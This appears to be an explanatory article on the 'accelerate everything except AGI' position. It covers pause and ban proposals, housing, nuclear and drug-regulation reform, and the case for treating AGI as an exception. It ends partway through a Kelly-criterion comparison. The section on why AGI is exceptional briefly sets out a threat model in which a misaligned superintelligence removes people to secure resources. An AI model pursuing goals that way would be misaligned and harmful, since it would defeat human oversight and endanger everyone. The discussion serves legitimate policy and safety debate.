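# The "accelerate everything except AGI" position on technological progress

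## What does "accelerate everything except AGI" mean?

"Accelerate everything except AGI", or the except-AGI position, is the view that rich countries should build homes and power stations and develop medicines much faster than they do now, while companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should slow down or stop. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

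The position is that societies hold back most technologies too much and that companies are pushing AGI forward too fast. Neither claim implies the other. The complaint that regulators take too long to license nuclear reactors rests on the record of past reactors, and it would stand even if AGI turned out to be harmless. The worry about AGI is a forecast about something new, and how good that forecast is doesn't depend on how many flats a country builds. An opponent's essay, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, fairly summarises how the two claims fit together, describing advocates of pausing AI as people who say they support technology and growth but make a single exception for AI because its risks are unique.

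People in this debate want to slow superintelligence and frontier AI as well as AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Many leading companies openly aim to build it within a decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Practical proposals tend to restrict frontier AI because AGI has no agreed threshold that a law could name. Narrow AI is built for one task or field, such as predicting protein structures or reading mammograms, and supporters of the except-AGI position generally want it sooner.

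Proponents make an exception for AGI because they see it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Someone can hold this position without thinking that AGI will probably end badly. In a comment on *The technology bucket error*, a July 2023 article by the AI pause campaigner Holly Elmore, one reader pointed out that somebody could expect a 90 per cent chance of an amazing future and still refuse to risk the other 10 per cent, because the stakes are so high and the course is so hard to reverse.

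### Where the view sits

Since the claims are independent, people can combine them in four ways.

| | AI faster | AI slower |
|---|---|---|
| Other technology faster | Effective accelerationism (e/acc) | The except-AGI position |
| Other technology slower | The status quo | General scepticism about technology |

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants all technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. General scepticism of technology is the older and more familiar reason to dislike AI. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain network Ethereum, sums up this view in *My techno-optimism* (2023) as "safety behind, dystopia ahead". The status quo is roughly that AI moves quickly while planning law, licensing and habit slow much else. Hardly anyone defends this mixture as an ideal, but it is what a country gets if nobody changes anything.

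People in the top row agree on more than you might expect from their quarrels. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the best-known statement of the accelerationist side, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen laments that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear plants that President Nixon proposed in 1973. Many people who want AGI stopped would agree with him.

The people in the right-hand column make a less comfortable alliance. *Conflicted on AI Politics*, written by someone who works in software and wants AI to move more slowly, expresses mixed feelings about joining forces with people who, in the writer's view, have done real harm to housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops by dwelling on the downsides of change. One reader of Elmore's essay called being pro-technology except for AI "fairly idiosyncratic", since it matches no standard ideology. Critics who think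 a society can only be more or less permissive towards technology as a whole doubt that a country could stay in the top-right cell for long.

The grid is crude. It groups together every technology other than AI, whereas Buterin's own programme, defensive acceleration, favours those that protect people and spread power. "AI slower" also covers anything from a six-month delay to a permanent ban.

### Stagnation as a reason to keep going

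Many pro-technology people refuse to make an exception for AGI because they fear stagnation, a long period of little or no growth in productivity, living standards and technical ability. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes stagnation as what happens when a more complex world creates more and harder obstacles faster than new ideas can clear them. In that case, the rapid growth of the last few centuries may turn out to have been an anomaly.

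Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, thinks a slowdown of this kind began around 1970. In a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, quoted at length in the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he said that progress accelerated from 1750 until the Concorde and the Apollo missions, then slowed nearly everywhere except in computing. He thinks society's institutions all depend on growth and expects society to unravel without it.

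The interview is useful because Thiel is not especially excited about AI. He guesses that it is about as big as the internet was in the late 1990s. He credits the internet with perhaps one percentage point of extra growth a year for ten or fifteen years, and he is unsure whether a similar boost from AI would end the stagnation. He would also like cures for dementia and trips to Mars, but he says, "If all we have is A.I., I will take it." He calls the alternative "total stagnation", as quoted in Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*.

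The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that Americans have lived through an unusual lull, with their country dominant and no radical technological change, and that the lull is ending whatever they do about AI. He expects a turbulent future whether or not they choose to have the benefits of cheap intelligence, so he concludes that "we should take the plunge". He gives little weight to detailed extinction scenarios because he thinks nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a technology, just as Gutenberg's contemporaries could not foresee those of the printing press.

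Andreessen argues that growth has three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, so growth must come from technology. Without growth, he foresees zero-sum politics, internal fighting and collapse. He calls AI a "universal problem solver". He says slowing it causes deaths that faster AI would have prevented, and he calls those deaths "a form of murder".

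Supporters of the except-AGI position can accept much of this. Andreessen's argument from three sources of growth supports technology in general, but not AGI in particular, and the energy programme in his manifesto, fission now and fusion later, would raise living standards without AGI. Thiel compares pursuing AI with doing nothing, whereas the position proposes pursuing other technologies. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asks of each great hope, such as settling space or ending disease, whether it is better to build AGI to solve the problem or to work on the problem directly. The list in *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* begins with abundant solar and nuclear energy. *Keep The Future Human* argues that AI that remains a tool under human control could deliver almost everything people hope to get from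 AGI.

The strength of this reply depends on why progress slowed. If permits, lawsuits and timid institutions caused the slowdown, reform can undo it without AGI, but reform will disappoint if the easy discoveries have run out. Thiel thinks both that institutions became averse to risk and that people ran out of ideas, and he allows that dementia may have no cure. Someone who leans towards the view that ideas ran out has much more reason to want a machine that can think of new ones, though Thiel suspects that AI may be clever only in a conformist way, which would not help.

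*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes a stronger objection. It argues that, according to simple growth models, AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more and so be the source of nearly all growth. Pausing it now would, on this view, be like pausing electricity in 1880. That may be right about how much growth a country would forgo, but an economy that grows at, say, three per cent a year on cheaper energy and better medicine is not stagnating, even if AGI would have made it grow at thirty per cent.

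### Where the position came from

Many of the people most afraid of AGI came from the corner of the grid opposite the sceptics. They moved among transhumanists, who hope to extend human life and abilities through technology, and rationalists, an online community that formed around the forum LessWrong. AI Impacts observes that researchers who try to make AI safe and researchers who try to make it more capable both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for getting there. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to give an AGI human values.

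People who fear AGI have often also wanted to build it. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before the field had that name, recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* packaged arguments that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had been making for years. The book alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build AGI himself.

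An AI Impacts blog post compares safety researchers to environmentalists who accept fossil fuels and work to make them cleaner. It ends with a wish for more people like the advocates of solar and nuclear power, who want abundant energy as much as oil companies do but reject fossil fuels. Applied to AI, this is the "accelerate everything except AGI" position, though the post doesn't use that name.

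The enthusiasm for speeding up everything else has a separate source. In July 2019, Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published *We need a new science of progress* in the Atlantic. They defined progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that no broad intellectual movement was trying to understand progress or speed it up, and proposed a discipline called "Progress Studies". A movement followed, and Collison lists the magazine *Works in Progress* and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy among the results on his website.

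For a few years, a person could belong to both crowds without much difficulty, but this became harder in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October. Meyer (2023) responded to the manifesto with *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

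For people with mixed views, the most important part of the manifesto was its list of enemies. Andreessen listed "existential risk" with "sustainability", "de-growth" and the Precautionary Principle (the rule that society should hold back an innovation until it is shown to be safe) as names for one long campaign against technology and life. This grouped people who feared AGI but supported nuclear power with the people who had opposed nuclear power.

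Elmore had already objected to this kind of classification in July. She wrote that "technology" includes things as different as ploughs, glucose monitors, computer viruses and chemical weapons, so its record, good or bad, does not settle what AGI will do. In his reply to Andreessen on 27 November, Buterin agreed that delaying technology by a decade does enormous harm, and he was uneasy about slowing even one sector because the sectors depend so much on one another. He still made an exception for AI because he saw it as a new type of mind that may overtake our own.

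The dispute has since reached the abundance movement, a loose coalition that wants governments to make it easier to build homes and energy projects. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis (2026) attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an old aversion, on the left and the right, to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

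### What "except" covers

People mean different things by "except," and an objection that defeats one version of the position may not defeat another. The four current versions differ in what they would stop and in what would end the stop.

The mildest kind of stop is a temporary pause. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. It did not call for a pause on AI development in general. Laboratories would spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and making existing systems more accurate and reliable. The companies did not pause and have long since trained models far beyond GPT-4, so anyone who revives the idea has to choose a new threshold.

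Unlike the pause, which has a set length, a ban until safety is shown would end only when certain conditions are met. The 2025 statement, signed by more than 130,000 people, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The one-sentence demand doesn't specify who would certify the consensus or measure the support. If the conditions were never met, the ban would in effect be permanent, which is what Pethokoukis objects to.

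The same statement is an example of a ban on superintelligence only, so somebody could sign it and still welcome an AI that does a chemist's job as well as a good chemist. *Keep The Future Human* draws the line lower and proposes preventing uncontrollable AGI as well. The gap between those lines depends on how quickly an AGI could help build something better than itself. If that took only a few months, a ban on superintelligence would have to take effect well before anyone reached it.

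In its weakest sense, "except" means that AGI still arrives, only later. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the leading laboratories to deliberately improve their models more slowly in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Goertzel, who considers the proposal built to fail, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly co-signed it, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all run companies at or near the frontier.

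How a pause is enforced matters as much as which version of the position is meant. In the comments on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one reader argued that if basic AI capability froze at 2027 levels, growth would still climb comfortably above five per cent a year as engineers adapted existing AI to robots and other uses. The post's author doubted this, replying that most advocates want to enforce a pause by limiting the supply of the specialised chips used to train AI, and that robot makers need those chips too, partly because they generate much of their training data in simulation. A limit on chips would therefore slow robots as well, though less than it would slow language models. A ban on superintelligence that left the chip supply alone would let robot makers carry on.

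## Who holds the position, and what do they want to speed up?

Few people use the label "accelerate everything except AGI", but many hold some version of the position. They include a think-tank economist, a pseudonymous forum writer, two of the researchers most convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone, and a California politician better known for housing policy. They differ on how firmly to stop AGI, and each has a particular area they most want to speed up.

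Samuel Hammond puts the view most plainly. He is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology. In his ninety-five theses on AI, published in 2024, he writes that a person can be an accelerationist about housing, transport, healthcare and commercial spaceflight and still worry about future AI. In another thesis he recommends "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors".

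His demands on AI companies are mild. He wants the federal government to require safety tests and disclosures for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He thinks most other proposed AI rules are premature or badly designed, and he does not ask for a pause. But although he considers the general spread of AI inevitable, he sees a single unified superintelligence as an ideological goal. He argues that two or three American companies are driving the race towards it and could choose not to, and that people could still use advanced AI to speed up science, cure diseases and solve fusion.

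Hammond also sees AI itself as a reason to deregulate other sectors. Legislators write laws expecting officials to enforce them imperfectly. AI lowers the cost of monitoring, so the same laws will be enforced more strictly without anyone having voted for that. A speed limit that police check now and then becomes a much harsher rule once software checks every car. He expects the whole legal code to become stricter in practice unless governments loosen the old rules.

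*Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, a 2023 LessWrong post, is by a writer who goes by Max H and is far more pessimistic about AGI. Max H had noticed that the early political victories of people worried about AGI were mostly restrictions, and wanted to describe what the extra time would be for. The post's list covers energy, spaceflight, life extension, genetic engineering, land value taxes, looser occupational licensing and charter cities, which are new towns with their own rules. It also includes Balsa Research, a small policy group run by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

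One of Max H's odder proposals is to replace the years-long process of approving a drug with a prediction market, in which traders bet on whether the drug meets fixed thresholds for benefit and harm while private insurers cover the liability. Max H also supports self-driving lorries and robots that run on existing AI models, and warns entrepreneurs only against businesses that depend on access to future frontier models.

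Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants above all to speed up technology that makes people smarter. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) reports that he suggests human intelligence amplification as a way to avoid extinction by AGI, perhaps the main one, assuming the world has already delayed AGI and the delay will not last forever. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has proposed that AI researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on human cognitive enhancement or on emulating human brains.

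Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AGI first. During the halt, biologists would find ways to make some researchers more intelligent. Those researchers would then work out how to build a superintelligence with reliably good goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can do today. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that the enhanced researchers would not have to become superintelligent themselves, only clever enough to build such a machine rather than grow it. "Growing" is their word for the current method, in which a company adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well and nobody chooses what ends up inside. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people and enhance them slowly.

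They do not think enhanced people could compete with unrestrained AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the idea to racing a cyborg horse, built with the technology of 1908, against a Model T. Genetic enhancement of embryos also takes time, and *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* argues that if AGI arrives within a decade or two, the enhanced children will hardly have started work. A halt of thirty years or more would remove that objection, but without enhancement or some other source of progress on safety, it is hard to say when the halt could end.

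Yudkowsky therefore wants to postpone superintelligence rather than renounce it, and the podcaster Daniel Faggella titled an interview with him *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. A commenter under *The costs of caution* reached the same conclusion by considering the benefits, and thought that smarter humans could eventually deliver the gains people expect from AGI, though it would take a lot longer.

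### Scott Wiener

Scott Wiener is the clearest example of a politician who backs both halves of the position. Wiener, a Democrat in the California senate, won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi is giving up in November 2026. *Scott Wiener Defeated California's NIMBYs. Can He Fix America's Housing Crisis?* (Mother Jones, 2025) describes him as something of a celebrity among liberals who want to build more. NIMBYs ("not in my back yard") oppose new building near their homes, and their opponents call themselves YIMBYs.

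Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first AI bill, which aimed to guard against catastrophic risks from AI systems. Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, into a transparency measure. According to his office's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new version followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had convened. Newsom signed it that September. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, calls it the country's first major state AI safety law.

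In December 2026 Wiener went much further. Lotz (2026), in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, reports that he wants to block recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) until strong guardrails exist, "if ever". He would also cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, and steer the rest towards consumer products and safety research. This cap would restrict how companies use their chips without limiting the number of chips, so a company could still serve existing models to as many customers as it liked. Congress would have to decide whether a robot maker's training runs count towards the cap.

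Pho points out that Wiener arrives as a freshman, though in a Democratic majority that appears ready to regulate AI. Wiener is also not an accelerationist in Hammond's sense. He wrote California's net neutrality law and has a long record of protecting tenants, so his housing and AI bills do not necessarily come from a single theory of technology.

People who write about abundance have begun to worry about AI too. Derek Thompson wrote the 2025 book *Abundance* with Ezra Klein, which brought the argument over housing regulation to a wide audience. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) asks why people at AI companies keep building something they say might destroy the world. More than 1,000 people, including several senior figures at AI companies, signed a July 2026 letter on slowing frontier AI development. Thompson observes that most people who write such things then go back to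 work and build more powerful AI.

### A foundation that pays for both

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both AI safety and faster growth. In 2025 it announced a fund that would spend at least $120 million over three years to speed up growth and science and to lower the cost of living (Berger and Reid, 2025, *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*). Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed $60 million, and other donors matched it. Patrick Collison also contributed. The fund took over existing Open Philanthropy work, including almost $27 million in housing grants since 2015 and more than $20 million since 2021 for faster science and technology.

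In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Alexander Berger, the foundation's head, and his colleague Oehlsen argue that markets underinvest in both. A new idea benefits everyone who uses it, but the inventor captures only a little of that benefit. Protection from a global catastrophe also benefits everyone, so markets provide too little of it as well. A charity does the most good where nobody else has a reason to pay. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and much weaker ones to make it safe, so most of the foundation's AI money goes to safety.

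They also deny that safety and progress are opposites. They quote Jason Crawford, a leading advocate of progress studies, who counts safety as one dimension of progress alongside speed, cost and power. Self-driving cars, for example, became more useful as they became safer. They admit that the two goals sometimes conflict. The foundation directs about a fifth of its grants for improving science itself to work that also helps biosecurity.

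Coefficient Giving does not clearly hold the except-AGI position. Berger and Oehlsen think the median outcome from AI is likely to be very positive, and they do not ask for a halt. They support advocacy for skilled immigration partly so that the United States and other democracies can attract the best AI talent, which a strict supporter of the position would see as speeding up the wrong thing. Open Philanthropy also helped found the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants to shape AI's path rather than block it. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* lists the costs of stalled progress among the things policymakers should not neglect.

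When the fund launched, one reader asked whether it was as good a use of money as the foundation's other work, since nobody had published a comparison. Berger replied that the foundation looks for grants that do about 2,100 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. Funding ordinary scientific research does about 70 times as much. A grant to improve science policy therefore has to do about 30 times as much good per dollar as funding research directly, by making the whole system work better. Berger agreed that this was a demanding standard and that it was reasonable to doubt the grants would meet it.

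Housing looks easier by the same measure. Berger said the foundation values one extra home in a very constrained American city at just over $400,000. A grant passes if it leads to one extra home for every $200 or so. That is plausible because the money pays for campaigning, and a single change in the law can allow tens of thousands of homes.

### Housing

In most American cities a zoning code limits what an owner may build on each plot, including the height, the number of homes and often the number of parking spaces. Exceeding the code requires special permission. In many places even a project that follows it needs approval from officials who can refuse, after a hearing that neighbours attend. If the officials approve it, opponents in California can still sue under the state's environmental review law, CEQA, arguing that the review missed something. The builder pays for the land throughout.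 Builders abandon some projects and never start many others. Berger and Oehlsen add that the rules persist partly because residents vote to limit building, while the people who would move in can't vote there yet.

The reforms mostly take away somebody's power to block projects. Wiener's SB 35 of 2017 requires cities that have fallen behind on their housing targets to approve projects that meet the cities' own written rules. In *Senator Wiener's Work on Transportation & Housing*, his office credits the law with speeding up nearly 2,000 affordable homes in San Francisco alone. A 2018 law, SB 828, changed how the state sets the targets, because wealthy towns had been using their influence to get low ones.

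Wiener's most ambitious idea took seven years to become law. In 2018 he proposed SB 827, which would have forced cities to allow apartment buildings near train stations and major bus lines. Cities, construction unions and tenants' groups opposed it, and it got four votes in its first committee, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Wants to Bring Social Housing and YIMBY Mandates to Washington*. Wiener thinks the row energised the YIMBY movement. In 2025 he tried again with SB 79, which would allow homes up to seven storeys near major transit stops, according to Capitol Weekly's *Capitol Spotlight*. Newsom signed it, along with a budget package that exempted most new homes on built-up urban land from CEQA.

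New York has also loosened its zoning rules. Open New York, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped to pass the "City of Yes" reform, which cuts parking requirements and makes it easier to add small flats to existing houses and turn offices into homes. The city's planners expect it to produce 80,000 extra homes over 15 years. At Berger's valuation, those homes would be worth about $32 billion, before discounting for the delay. They would add only about two per cent to the city's housing stock, and Berger and Reid acknowledge that policymakers put the shortage in the hundreds of thousands.

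The most famous estimate of how much housing restrictions slow the whole economy comes from a 2019 paper by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti. They modelled 220 American metropolitan areas and asked what would have happened if the most productive ones, such as New York and San Francisco, had let more people move in. They concluded that housing restrictions had lowered the growth of the American economy by 36 per cent between 1964 and 2009. Bryan Caplan, an economist who favours deregulation, later found arithmetic errors in the paper that made the gains from loosening restrictions look too small. Another economist, Brian Greaney, then reworked the calculation and reported that the published results did not follow from Hsieh and Moretti's own model, and that the correct ones were far smaller.

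This matters most for people who offer housing reform as a substitute for the growth that AGI might bring, because they need Hsieh and Moretti's large estimate and should not rely on it. The case for reform as a way to lower rents doesn't depend on that estimate. Berger's figure of $400,000 a home also counts higher incomes for movers and lower carbon emissions, and faster innovation is a fairly small part of it.

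It is still unclear whether the Californian laws have led to many more homes. A CalMatters article that Valleywide Newspaper reprinted in 2026 as *Scott Wiener passed laws that made it easier to build in California* warned that it might be some time before anyone could tell. Buildings take years to finish after a law passes, and high interest rates or building costs can stop a project even when no neighbour opposes it.

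### Nuclear power

Anyone who wants to build a reactor in the United States needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company submits a design and a site, answers questions from the commission's staff, and pays for the staff's time by the hour. An environmental review runs at the same time. Before the plant may operate, the commission checks that the company built what it described. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its application to certify one design. It applied at the end of 2016 and got its final certificate in January 2023.

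Berger and Oehlsen argue that worry about nuclear safety has gone too far, since nuclear power is one of the safest forms of energy. They also blame the industry's own carelessness, because poor operational safety contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They write that because of the backlash no new plant came online for 30 years, but dozens of reactors already under construction opened after 1979. Utilities had also begun to cancel orders before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012.

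Reformers want the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to meet deadlines, scrutinize each reactor in proportion to its danger and quickly approve copies of a design it has already approved. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, about four times the present level.

Peter Lang, an Australian researcher, estimated in 2017 that nuclear power could have replaced enough coal and gas to prevent up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution. His calculation assumed that reactor costs would have kept falling after the 1960s as they had before, and that the industry would have kept growing as quickly. The cost assumption is the weak point. Arnulf Grubler found that France's reactors became more expensive as its nuclear programme went on, even though the country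 had one state utility, standard designs and few of the legal fights that American utilities faced.

Recent American projects also suggest that licensing is only part of the problem. The commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. NuScale already had its certificate when its first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled its order in November 2023 because the power would have cost too much. Faster licensing would have saved NuScale years and a lot of money, but it would not by itself have kept construction at Vogtle on schedule. A country probably has to build the same reactor many times to learn to do that.

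### Biomedicine

A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. Then the company runs trials on people, usually in three phases: a small one for safety, a larger one to find the right dose and look for signs that the drug works, and a third with hundreds or thousands of patients to show that it does. An ethics board must approve each trial, and the regulator reviews the results at the end. This process often takes ten years or more, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients.

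Only some of that time protects patients. Berger and Oehlsen say ethics boards were created in response to serious abuses of research subjects in the twentieth century and have prevented others. But they argue that approval now often delays useful, low-risk research by months. Berger and Reid complain that the main American funders of science burden researchers with paperwork and prefer safe, incremental projects.

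Slow trials also affect which drugs companies look for. A company usually patents a drug before testing it, so every year of trials uses up a year of the patent. A drug for late-stage cancer can be tested quickly because many of the patients will die soon. One that prevents cancer might need a trial of fifteen or twenty years, leaving little of the patent. In 2015, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies invest too little in drugs that need long trials. They estimated the loss at 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in a single year.

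One remedy is to accept earlier evidence, such as a blood test or scan that predicts survival. Budish and his colleagues found more research on cancers for which regulators already did this. But many drugs that shrink a tumour on a scan do not lengthen lives, so a regulator who accepts weak early evidence will approve some expensive drugs that don't work. The figure of 890,000 is also based on the assumption that the missing research would have succeeded about as often as the research companies did carry out.

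Regulators have recently tried to reduce waiting times. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced vouchers that would cut its final review of selected drugs, already one of the shorter stages, from around a year to one or two months. British rules that took effect in April 2026 let researchers make one application for both ethical and regulatory approval, which speeds up the start of a trial. The Covid-19 vaccines are better evidence of how much time can be saved. They went from the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation in under a year because governments paid companies to overlap the trial phases and start manufacturing before the results were in.

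Funding matters as well as rules. Coefficient Giving has helped pay for large trials of vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, diseases whose patients are mostly too poor to attract drug companies. It also funds David Baker, a Nobel prize-winning biochemist whose laboratory uses AI to design proteins that could neutralise snake venom or serve as vaccines. Supporters of the except-AGI position want more narrow AI of this kind.

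### Could these fields advance without AGI?

Max H meant the list in *Concrete positive visions* to cheer people up and asked readers to set aside their usual pessimism while reading it, but many remained pessimistic. One commenter replied that many of the listed problems had been stuck for longer than Max H had left to live. The commenter expected the rest of Max H's life after a successful AGI ban to resemble the last 60 years, but with more regulations and an older population, and gave odds of 999 to 1 that Max H would live no more than another 60 to 100 years.

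One reader pointed out that life extension is hard to test because nobody knows whether an anti-ageing treatment works until the people who took it have grown old, whereas AI might predict the result in advance. The same reader thought space travel was almost as hopeless, since nobody could buy a ticket to the moon 53 years after people first landed there. Others argued that a shrinking society has fewer people to think of new ideas and must devote more of its effort to looking after the old, while with AGI the amount of thinking a society can do would no longer depend on its population.

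The gloomiest forecast came from outside the thread, from the blogger Scott Alexander, to whom Max H's post responds. Alexander had written that he expected a short and grim future if humanity never gets AI. He thought it would most likely end in an engineered pandemic, or otherwise in some mixture of stagnation, authoritarian government and collapsing birth rates. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of death or steep decline within a century without AI at more than 50 per cent. He still did not think AGI should be built as soon as possible, because a short and careful pause could make AI much safer while adding little to the other dangers.

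Max H agreed with more of this than the critics seem to have expected. Max H accepted that humanity will eventually need AGI for a good future and disputed only how soon, since people who oppose a pause often attach a short deadline to the claim. Max H also conceded that many items on the list were speculative, and that the arguments against a pause would be much more compelling if all of them were as hopeless as making a superintelligence safe in the near future. But Max H replied that the critics were being selective, because they doubted cryonics, charter cities and cheap spaceflight, while Max H was only extending the same doubt to one more technology.

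Readers in the thread also answered some of the pessimism directly. One called climate change exactly the sort of problem that a competent civilisation should solve without AGI, since nuclear power has been a mature technology for decades. Another suspected that the belief that governments could never stop superintelligence and the belief that nothing else will improve both come from doubt that people can coordinate. If governments did stop superintelligence, that would perhaps be some reason to expect better of them elsewhere, but forbidding things and permitting them are different skills, and planning systems are already very good at blocking new flats.

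The critics' case is weaker when the obstacle is permission. The commenter who offered 999 to 1 imagined robots turning an empty field into a new Hong Kong within a year, but only in places that allow such buildings, and conceded that AGI would not really solve land use. The commenter also thought that medical AI would have to be overwhelmingly and obviously superhuman to get past the regulators. An AGI would therefore face many of the rules that Wiener and the drug-trial reformers are already trying to change. SB 79 went from four committee votes to law in seven years without AGI.

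Research on ageing is harder to speed up, because following fifty-year-olds to age ninety takes forty years under any reform. Unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts a longer life, each round of testing will take decades. People who want AGI mainly so that they themselves will not die have the strongest reason to oppose a long halt.

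## Why make an exception of AGI and not of other technologies?

Supporters of the except-AGI position think governments have been too cautious about housing, reactors and medicines, so they have to explain why AGI calls for more caution. Their argument has four premises:

1. When an ordinary technology fails, it harms some people in some places, and the rest can correct the mistake.
2. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, might leave nobody able to correct anything.
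3. The companies building it would keep much of the gain if it went well, while nearly all the people who would die if it went badly have no say.
4. Slowing down would make the bad outcome less likely.

If all four are true, governments have a reason to restrain AGI that they don't have for flats or reactors.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin gives examples of ordinary technological failures. Smog choked London in 1952, and industrial chemicals thinned the ozone layer. In both cases people later repaired the damage with better technology and new rules, though Buterin stresses that they had to decide to do it. London could still respond with new laws because the smog, though deadly, did not destroy the city.

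Buterin thinks superintelligence is different even from the other great dangers. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the worst climate change would leave "islands of civilization" to start again from, but a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars. He argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who might interfere, so a machine could have reason to remove people without hating them. He calls this a speculative hypothesis, though one that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 per cent on average.

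The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a normal technology, one that spreads slowly through firms and institutions and gives people time to notice its faults. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will probably begin to improve itself within about a decade, and that the resulting models will make today's assumptions about AI's limits useless. Much of the disagreement over making an exception of AGI comes from this dispute. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AGI belongs in the same class as electricity, and people can fix its failures as they appear.

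The builders of AGI would die along with everyone else in an extinction, which gives them a reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one. A company that sells a faulty lift has to pay the people it injures. An AI company that caused an extinction would lose its own value and its employees' lives, a tiny fraction of the total loss, and no court would be left to hold it liable for the rest.

### The Kelly comparison

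In his March 2023 essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization", Scott Alexander tried to explain how someone can regret the over-regulation of nuclear power and still want AI slowed. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that he might accept up to a 2 per cent chance of existential catastrophe in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much of his money a gambler should stake on a favourable bet. The share is f = p − (1 − p)/b, where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. *Kelly bet on everything* (2020) gives the example of a bet at even odds (b = 1) with a 55 per cent chance of winning, on which the gambler should stake 10 per cent.

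A slightly better bet has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake. The formula gives 0.6 − 0.4/1 = 0.2, so a gambler with $1,000 should stake $200. If he wins, he has $1,200 and stakes $240 next time, and if he loses, he has $800 and stakes $160. After 100 bets, with the expected 60 wins and 40 losses, he has about $7,500.

A bolder gambler stakes everything each time. Every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so after ten bets his average result is about $6,200, compared with about $1,480 for the cautious gambler. But the bold gambler has money left only if he wins all ten bets, which happens about six times in a thousand. In those cases he has more than a million dollars, and otherwise he has nothing. Each extra bet raises both his average result and his chance of losing everything.

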